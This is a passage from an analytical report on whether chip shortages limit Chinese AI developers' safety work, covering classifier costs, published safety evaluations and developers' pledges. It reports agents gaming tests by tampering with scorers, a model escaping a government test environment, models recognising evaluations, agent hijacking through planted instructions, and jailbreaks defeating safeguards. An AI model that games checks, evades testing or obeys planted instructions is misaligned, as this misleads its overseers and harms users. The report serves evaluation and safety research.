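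Smaller developers are at a further disadvantage because a test like Zero Energy takes months to build, whether the company using it has 5,000 chips or 100,000. Developers can reduce this burden by sharing tests. Paul Triolo, also writing for Asia Society, describes OpenCompass, an evaluation system from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers hundreds of benchmarks and increasingly serves as common infrastructure. But Triolo points out that a serious evaluation needs access to a model's internal workings and to versions saved during training. There is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand such access to companies' models before release. A developer still needs its own staff and chips for those tests.

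Safety research can take far more compute than testing. To find out which of four training methods makes a model least likely to deceive its users, researchers might train one model with each method, using 2,000 chips for three weeks per model. The experiment would take 4 × 2,000 × 3 = 24,000 chip-weeks, which is about 5% of what the 20,000-chip developer has in a cycle and 18% of what a 5,000-chip developer has. This is why, in 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new research programme on controlling very capable AI.

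Researchers with few chips can work on smaller models, as Qwen did in its early days, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The scarcity argument is much more convincing for large experiments than for routine tests. A Chinese lab could easily run AISI's short cyber tests and still be unable to spare the chips to compare training methods.

### Where an extra chip would go

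Even if a shortage squeezes safety work, ending the shortage might not help much. That depends on how a developer would use additional chips, and the share it now gives to safety is a poor guide to that. Suppose the company with 20,000 chips uses the equivalent of 100 of them for safety work all year, an average share of 0.5%, and then rents 5,000 more.

| What the company does with 5,000 new chips | Extra chips for safety | Share of the new chips | New average share |
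|---|---|---|---|
| gives them all to training and serving | 0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| divides them as before | 25 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| starts a safety experiment that it had postponed | 500 | 10% | 2.4% |

The company's average share before the purchase is the same in every row, so an outsider who knew only that figure couldn't predict which row would come true. The scarcity argument depends on something like the last row, where the shortage was holding back work the company already wanted to do.

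There are good reasons to expect an outcome closer to the first row. Moonshot already had customers waiting for its next chips when it paused new subscriptions after the Kimi K3 launch. According to Graylin, text chatbots and assistants earn little inside China, so the labs increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth, and a chip that serves those customers brings in revenue straight away. The labs also badly want chips for training.

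If a lab does safety work mainly to satisfy regulators, it has little reason to do more than they require, so extra chips would add almost nothing to its safety work. A shortage wouldn't cut much either, because the lab has to do the required work before it can launch.

For voluntary safety work, the effect of a shortage depends on whether anyone at the lab has asked for chips and been refused. A safety team with a 24,000-chip-week experiment waiting for approval could use a new shipment immediately. If nobody has proposed such an experiment, the shipment would go to training and customers.

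## Safeguard classifiers when there are too few chips to serve users

A safeguard classifier flags harmful requests or answers so that the service can block them. It uses compute on every request, whereas developers run most safety tests only once per release. If a developer already has more users than its chips can handle, any chips it uses for the classifier are unavailable for answering users. A shortage of serving compute should therefore affect classifiers more directly than any other safety work.

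### How a classifier screens a conversation

In a typical system, screening has three steps:

1. A classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers. It gives the request a score, roughly the probability that it is harmful. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the service refuses.
2. If the request passes, the main model starts writing, and a classifier scores the answer as it grows.
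3. If that score crosses its own threshold, the service intervenes. It can stop the answer, pass the conversation to a slower and more accurate classifier, or go back a little and have the main model try again.

For example, someone might ask a chatbot how to store swimming-pool chemicals. The request is harmless and passes the first check. If the answer starts to explain how to make a poisonous gas, the second check cuts it off.

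*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Anthropic. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it doesn't need to wait for the end. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A stricter threshold would stop more attacks but also turn away more ordinary users.

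The software around the classifier has to work too. When outside testers attacked an early version, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Guard models and probes

One of the two main ways to build a classifier is to use a guard model, a separate language model that is usually smaller than the one it protects. A guard model has to process the whole conversation itself, so it takes up chip memory and runs every token through its own parameters.

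A probe needs far less compute because it reuses work the main model has already done. As the main model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the service normally discards. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system, compares a probe with a guard model for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Gemma itself needs 54 billion, by the same rule of thumb of two operations per parameter. The guard model would therefore add about 15% to the arithmetic,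 and the probe less than 0.001%.

Probes have drawbacks. A probe depends on one model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model, whereas a guard model can protect any model. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports that probes trained on short conversations did badly on long ones. Training on long conversations cost over ten times as much, so the researchers redesigned the probe instead. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

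### How the cost fell from 24% to 1%

Anthropic's 2025 system used only guard models and added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve users. The 2026 system adds roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage for a model that needs less compute to run.

Most of the compute saving comes from running the larger classifier on only a minority of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a pair of classifiers. The smaller one, which used a third as much compute as the larger, checked every conversation and passed about 10% of them on. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per conversation, 100 conversations take 33 units in the first stage and 10 in the second, so the smaller classifier accounts for 77% of the total.

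They then replaced the smaller guard with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on only about 5.5% of conversations. By the same calculation, 100 conversations take 5.5 units of compute instead of 43, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

The system that used less compute was also harder to break. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system marked only 0.05% of requests to be refused.

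However, this filter detects only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A filter that also covered cyberattacks and fraud would probably pass on more conversations. If it passed on 20% of conversations, the overhead would rise from about 1% to nearly 4%.

Kramár and colleagues at Google say that using a model as capable as the main one to monitor every conversation could double the cost of serving. They found that a probe that handled the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They tested only requests related to cyberattacks, and checked only what users wrote, not the model's answers. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

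### What a full fleet loses

Suppose a developer's chips can answer 1,000,000 requests a day without a classifier. If a classifier adds a fraction *c* to the compute for each request, the same chips can answer 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + *c*) a day.

| Safeguard | Extra compute | Requests answered per day | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 1,000,000 | 0% |
| a monitor as large as the main model | 100% | 500,000 | 50% |
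| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | 808,000 | 19% |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | 1% | 990,000 | 1% |

The developer loses these requests only when its fleet is full. At 80% of capacity, even the 2025 classifiers would fit, because 0.80 × 1.237 is about 0.99. They would raise the electricity bill without making users wait. Because traffic varies over the day, a developer might face pressure to cut back on classifiers for only a few hours each evening.

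With the 2025 compute overhead, a developer whose chips were all in use could serve almost a quarter more requests by switching its classifiers off. With the 2026 overhead, it could serve only 1% more, a small gain for the legal and reputational risk. Scarcity was therefore a much stronger reason to go without classifiers in early 2025 than it is now, provided that Chinese developers can build the kind with lower overhead.

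Chinese developers could probably build probes of this kind, because Anthropic and Google have published their methods and a developer has full access to its own model's activations. A developer would still need a large set of labelled conversations, engineers to build the system and people to test it with attacks. This work mostly takes staff and time, and more chips wouldn't remove that need. None of the Chinese systems described below is known to use such a probe.

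### Alibaba's Qwen3Guard

Alibaba has published the most about its classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of guard models that anyone can download and use. The models have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and cover 119 languages and dialects. Each labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", so a service can choose whether to block controversial text.

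Each size has two versions. The generative version takes a request or a finished answer and generates a verdict as text. The streaming version scores every token as the main model produces it. Like a probe, it has a small scoring layer on top of a language model, but that language model is a separate copy of Qwen3 that has to run alongside the main model, so it needs about as much compute as a guard model.

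The table gives average F1 scores on English tests. F1 falls when a classifier misses harmful text or raises false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. The last column is a rough estimate of the computation each guard would add to DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token.

| Size (parameters) | Requests, generative | Answers, generative | Answers, streaming | Added arithmetic on R1 |
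|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 1.6% |
| 4 billion | 89.3 | 83.7 | 81.8 | 11% |
| 8 billion | 90.0 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 22% |

The best earlier guard models averaged 87.0 on requests and 79.9 on answers. The comparison somewhat favors Qwen3Guard, because its averages use whichever of its strict and permissive settings did better on each test. Even so, a developer short of chips could use the smallest model instead of the largest, with less than a tenth of the computation, and lose about two points on these tests. The gap might be larger against skilled attackers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that targeted attacks may get past all the sizes.

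The streaming version saves the most computation on long answers. To imitate it with the generative version, the researchers sent the whole answer so far back to the guard after every 32 tokens. For a 3,200-token answer, the guard then processes about 162,000 tokens, 50 times as many as the streaming version. The streaming version also detects harm fairly quickly. In a test on 813 answers, its first alarm fell within the first sentence that human annotators had marked as harmful in nearly 86% of cases. It was slower when the main model wrote out its reasoning first, catching about two-thirds of cases within 128 tokens.

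Zhao and colleagues also tested the third kind of intervention, going back and regenerating the text. With the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard monitoring a small Qwen model, the share of answers that a larger Qwen model classified as safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. This delayed each answer by an average of 70 tokens. Most of the test requests were harmful, so the average delay on ordinary traffic would be much shorter.

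A guard model can also save serving compute if the developer uses it in training, which is done only once. The team rewarded the same small model for answers that Qwen3Guard classified as safe. When the reward measured only safety, the model learned to refuse almost everything. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the model's safety score from an independent classifier rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, and it refused less often than before.

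These are test results, so they don't show how much of Alibaba's own traffic Qwen3Guard screens. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from an American non-profit, reports that the Qwen team works on the model's safety and Alibaba's security team adds a second layer.

### Z.ai's classifiers and DeepSeek's risk control

Z.ai has disclosed much less. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it listed "safety classifiers" and an "online safety controller" among the responsibilities of its Safety Center. It didn't explain there how the classifiers work or what share of conversations they check. The institute's index doesn't cover Moonshot or MiniMax.

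DeepSeek described its safeguard system in the supplement to its R1 paper, which Nature published in 2025. After each round of a conversation, the service checks the user's message against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3. V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of the standards, and the service uses that judgment to decide whether to retract the conversation.

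Like Anthropic's newer system, DeepSeek's runs a check that needs very little compute before one that needs much more. V3 is as large as R1, so a review uses a lot of compute, but V3 reviews only conversations with a keyword match. DeepSeek doesn't say what share of conversations that is. If it were one in ten, and a review used as much compute as the conversation, the overhead would be 10%. A review probably uses less, because V3 mostly processes input, which takes less chip time per token than generating output.

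DeepSeek tested its models with and without the system on 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English. It then repeated the test with jailbreak prompts added to the questions. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
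| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

With risk control, R1 was about as safe as the two American models on plain questions and safer than both against jailbreaks. Without it, R1 gave three times as many unsafe answers to plain questions and twenty times as many to jailbreaks. Most of the protection against jailbreaks therefore came from the system around the model. DeepSeek wrote the questions and ran the tests itself, so the comparison with its rivals deserves some caution, but it had little reason to make its own unfiltered model look bad. All the questions were risky, so the tests didn't measure how many harmless conversations the system blocks. The tests also predate the V4 models that DeepSeek offers now.

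DeepSeek might not have disclosed this information without outside pressure. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team clarified technical details, including some about safety, in response to comments from Nature's reviewers. A company may be running filters even if it has published nothing about them.

### Whether anyone has cut filters to save chips

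When a service is busy, the developer could save compute by filtering less thoroughly. It could switch to a smaller guard model, check only a sample of conversations, stop checking answers, or send fewer doubtful cases to the second stage, which uses more compute.

No source cited here shows a Chinese developer doing any of these things. The accounts of Qwen3Guard, Z.ai's classifiers and DeepSeek's risk control don't mention them, nor do the reports on the Kimi K3 launch, when Moonshot paused new subscriptions.

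This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a company would be unlikely to announce it. But outsiders could test for it by sending the same 500 risky questions to a chatbot at its busiest hour and again in the middle of the night. If the service behaved like R1 in DeepSeek's tests, it would give about 43 unsafe answers with its filter on and 126 with it off. A gap that large would be easy to detect, but the test might miss a smaller change, such as a switch to a weaker guard model.

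### Political filtering uses the same machinery

Chinese law requires public chatbots to have a political filter, and the same filter can detect other harms with little extra compute. Qwen3Guard's categories include "Politically Sensitive Topics", violence, self-harm and non-violent crime, and the model can assign any of these labels after processing the text once. DeepSeek's review uses a similar list of standards, which covers compliance with local laws and policies as well as weapons and cybercrime.

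If every conversation needs a political check anyway, switching off the check for weapons would save almost no compute. This weakens the case that a chip shortage makes Chinese developers drop their filters. A developer could still save compute by leaving out a separate, more specialised classifier that the law doesn't require.

Even when one classifier covers many harms, its developers may give some more attention than others. Zhao and colleagues built a test set for political content, with 1,412 requests and 4,038 answers. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on the requests, while the best earlier guard model scored 48.3. Qwen3Guard has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, which presumably fall under "Violent" with all other weapons. Anthropic built its classifiers specifically for such weapons and paid people to spend thousands of hours attacking them. Having more chips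 wouldn't by itself lead Qwen3Guard's developers to do such specialised work.

### When someone else hosts the model

System-level filters don't come with downloaded parameters, so a company that hosts R1 itself starts without DeepSeek's risk control system. DeepSeek acknowledges the problem and advises such companies to add a similar one.

That leaves only the model-level safeguards, which can be uneven. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, called the open-weight model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

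A chip shortage could lead to more unsafe answers even if the developer filters everything it serves. When its service is full, some users will go to other companies that host the same model, perhaps without a filter. If 20 of every 100 people with a risky question went to an unfiltered host, unsafe answers would rise from 8.5 to about 12 per 100, based on the rates DeepSeek measured for R1 on plain questions. If the developer instead switched off its filter and kept all 100 users, there would be 25 unsafe answers.

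The other hosts can add their own filters, and Qwen3Guard is free to use, but they have to run it on their own chips. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it won't install a filter.

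## Outside safety tests of Chinese models

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, so they know much more about how Chinese models behave than about what the developers spend on safety. Most tests of safeguards use one of two attacks, jailbreaks or agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. Other tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure a model's abilities rather than its safeguards.

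CAISI, the US government's testing body, has published several evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Its announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek results quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore has a reason to publicise Chinese models' weak results, though anyone with enough chips could repeat the public parts of its tests.

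### CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi, September 2025 to May 2026

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two probably did no better.

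On average, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The ratio doesn't show how often the agents were hijacked, since rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

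CAISI next evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025. It reported on the model's abilities and political censorship, but not on jailbreaks or hijacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model solved 40% of the tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. This may be the result of deliberate training by Moonshot or of the Chinese texts the model learned from, so the figures are poor evidence of how much Moonshot worked to control the model's answers.

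CAISI (2026) also covered only ability and cost in its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI used some private tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, and put the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A developer's choice of safety tests could just as easily make its model look safer than it is.

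### CAISI on GLM-5.2

CAISI tested safeguards again in July 2026, this time on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. For the hijacking test, CAISI gave each model tasks in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in the invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers had 31 publicly known attacks. For each model and type of attack, the real test used the one that had worked best on practice cases.

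None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks on a single task. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

To test refusals, CAISI sent each model 30 requests for help with hacking, all with an openly malicious purpose such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of 10 longer tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Those tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and security staff do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a developer might reasonably want its model to help with them.

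GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded only whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave long, wrong answers would score as badly as one that gave useful ones.

According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests privately, but if it didn't, a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the reason. Sending 30 hacking requests, once without a jailbreak and once with each of 30 jailbreaks, produces 930 answers. At 5,000 tokens each, that is under 5 million tokens, or about four seconds of the traffic that White reported for Moonshot.

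### AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before anyone could download it. The institutes therefore tested it in a hosted setup, which limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

One test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. A human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. On a set of 41 exploit-development tasks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

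Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. If the hosted service had filters, they didn't stop it either.

In August, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that a security firm had found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment. The article also noted similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. None of these three companies is as short of chips as Moonshot.

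| Published | Model | Refusals or jailbreaks | Hijacking | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | tested | tested | tested |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | tested |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | tested |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | tested | tested | tested |
| July 2026 (with AISI) | Kimi K3 | hacking tasks only | – | tested |

The jailbreak and hijacking results in these evaluations come mostly from tests of DeepSeek and Z.ai models. None of the evaluations has a MiniMax or Qwen model as its main subject.

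### The filters that CAISI left out

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models was uneven because the models had different safeguards. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers with only their model-level safeguards. It used the American models through cloud services with their system-level safeguards switched on, including classifiers for particular dangers where the developer had set them up. The ability scores don't have this problem because CAISI tested ability using versions of the leading American models with those filters off.

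CAISI chose this arrangement because it matches what people get when they run each model in the usual way. It is a sensible way to measure the danger to the public, but it doesn't fully measure how carefully the developers work because it leaves out everything a Chinese company does to protect its own service. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's services might give different results.

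In Anthropic's tests of Claude and DeepSeek's tests of R1, filters cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from about 86% to under 5%. The companies used different attacks, so it is partly luck that the numbers are so close. Still, a tester who compared one model with filters to the other without them would find a gap of roughly 80 points in favour of the filtered model.

If CAISI used the same arrangement in 2025, filters might explain much of the gap between 94% and 8%, but the result for gpt-oss is evidence against this. It was one of the four American models in that evaluation, and it is an open-weight model whose download doesn't include a filter. If the 8% is a simple average of all four models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests (4 × 8%), even if the other three refused everything. Training alone would then have made gpt-oss far more resistant than R1-0528.

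CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 without filters, which makes comparisons among the Chinese models fairer. Its finding that GLM-5.2 was more robust than other Chinese open-weight models is therefore better evidence about the developers' own work than any of its comparisons with American models.

### Attacks through DeepSeek's own service

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API so that the test would include any filters DeepSeek applies. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

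DeepSeek's risk control system did far better against jailbreaks in the company's own test of R1. DeepSeek may use that system in its chatbot but not in its API. The attacks may also have avoided the keywords that trigger a review, or fooled the model that does the review. FAR.AI's results don't show which explanation is correct, but they show that using DeepSeek's own service was not enough to protect against simple attacks.

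Struppek and colleagues estimate that the three attacks would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without changes.

That is the most useful detail in these tests for assessing the scarcity argument. DeepSeek could have found this fault by trying a published attack on its new model, which takes a few minutes and almost no compute. Fixing it would have taken some extra safety training, which needs well under 1% of a model's training compute, by the earlier estimate for R1. DeepSeek might have lacked time before the release or staff assigned to check, or it might have thought that fixing one jailbreak was pointless when attackers would find another. These explanations are more plausible than a lack of chips.

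Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest flagship, had the same weakness. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% under a simple attack (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

Both developers had clearly done some safety training, since their models refused nearly every direct request and an untrained model would not. But the models lacked resistance to people who try to get around the refusals. A developer can build that resistance by collecting attacks, training the model on them and attacking it again, work that red-teamers do.

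The security company Mindgard had also broken the safeguards of two Kimi models in July. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026), a BBC report, describes how K2.6 and K3 Swarm gave Mindgard's researchers advice on biological weapons and assassinations. By late September, Moonshot was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard, and it told the BBC that it welcomed outside input. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from such publicity, but FAR.AI's results make its finding easy to believe.

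### Chinese testers

The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese models, as American and British institutions have. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's tests of 13 models, eight of them Chinese. The 13 included at least one model each from Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba, but none from DeepSeek.

The laboratory tested whether models could hack, manipulate opinions, deceive people and copy themselves to other machines without permission. It also studied agents that develop unsafe behavior as they add to their own memory and tools. These are mostly dangerous-capability evaluations, and some concern loss of human control, a risk that visitors to the Chinese companies rarely heard about.

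In the hacking challenges, the models handled easy and medium tasks quickly but failed whenever a task needed long planning. They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they couldn't correct their own mistakes. Liu and colleagues finished testing on 31 January 2026, and less than six months later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack. A developer that relied on those results would have badly underestimated its newest model.

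In another experiment, training a model on data in which 1–5% of the examples were flawed was enough to make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. A company might therefore spend a lot on safety testing and still release a deceptive model because its staff missed a small batch of bad data.

These tests also show that an institution in China can get the compute to evaluate a model as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But the laboratory tested models that were already available, so its results don't show what the developers checked beforehand.

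Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, ran the biological and chemical tests for the laboratory's first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It has since worked closely with the developer Z.ai, three of whose employees contributed to Concordia's risk framework for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This partnership could give Concordia better access to Z.ai's work, but it makes Concordia a less independent judge of Z.ai's models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own benchmark for frontier risks, described in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

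### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model that recognises a safety test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found evaluation awareness in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in the Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

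This could distort a comparison over time. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful tasks when it recognises a test and 70% when it doesn't. An early version that never recognises tests scores 70%. If the next version recognises 60% of them, it scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85%. The score has risen by 15 points, although the model still refuses only 70% of harmful tasks from real users.

Evaluation awareness probably affects realistic agent scenarios more than short, blunt requests, because a made-up office or company network contains more clues that it is a test. This awareness might partly explain GLM-5.2's good hijacking result, although CAISI's assessment does not measure it. It is much less of a problem for bad results, because a model that helps an attacker even when it suspects a test is unlikely to be more careful with a real one.

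American models also show evaluation awareness, so it is not a sign of neglect by Chinese developers. It may come with better reasoning. It also means that good tests take more work, because testers have to build more convincing scenarios and read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. A developer with few chips or few staff would find that harder than sending a list of standard questions.

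### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, the American company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4% of attempts in chemistry and 2.9% in biology.

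Those figures are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's much higher 98–100%. Gray Swan counts single attempts, whereas FAR.AI reports how often an attack works after its staff have developed it. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, attackers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 2.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, a person who made 100 of them at that rate would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94).

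Another of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Each model goes through 25 scenarios several times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of scenarios. Faisal does not name the models, so the article can't be used to rank Chinese developers.

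The American results matter to the scarcity argument because they suggest that plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google and xAI have far more chips than any of the five Chinese developers, yet these two models cheated more often than all four open-weight ones. Results also varied widely within Google, whose Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8%.

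Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Faisal notes that Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### What a test result says about spending

A weak result can mean that the developer made little effort or that it put its effort into the wrong thing. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request but almost no jailbroken ones, as one would expect if its safety training consisted mainly of direct requests. DeepSeek could have used ten times as many examples of the same kind and ended up with much the same model. An outsider who saw only the results under attack might conclude that it had made almost no effort.

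Some weak results are deliberate. A company that wants to sell a coding agent to security teams has a reason to let it develop exploits, and Z.ai may have made this choice for GLM-5.2. Moonshot also deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) says the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that were better at hacking than the best existing models.

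That measure probably needed very little compute, because leaving data out doesn't make a training run longer. It did need people to decide what to remove and to check that the model could still write good code. A low hacking score could result from careful safety work or just from a weak model, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

Good results are also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public hijacking attacks, but Z.ai had access to those attacks too, and training a model to ignore known attacks takes fairly little compute. The automated attacks were new to the model, so they are a better test of resistance, and GLM-5.2 still outperformed the other open-weight models against them. But CAISI ran them on only one task, so the result is weak evidence for a general advantage.

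A developer can also get good behaviour without paying for most of the work behind it, by training its model on answers from a stronger model that refuses harmful requests. Some of those refusals may carry over, and its test results would then partly reflect another company's red-teaming and safety training.

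## What Chinese developers promise and publish about safety

A developer's own documents could show what outside tests don't, such as which tests it ran before a release and how many people worked on them. Most of the five developers have signed public promises to do safety work, but they have published much less about how they do it.

### The pledges of 2024 and 2025

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises arranged by the British and South Korean governments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers also approached Chinese companies, and Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only one that signed. The signers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold.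 They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a severe risk below the threshold (quoted in MLex, 2025). More Chinese companies, apparently including MiniMax, joined the list in February 2025.

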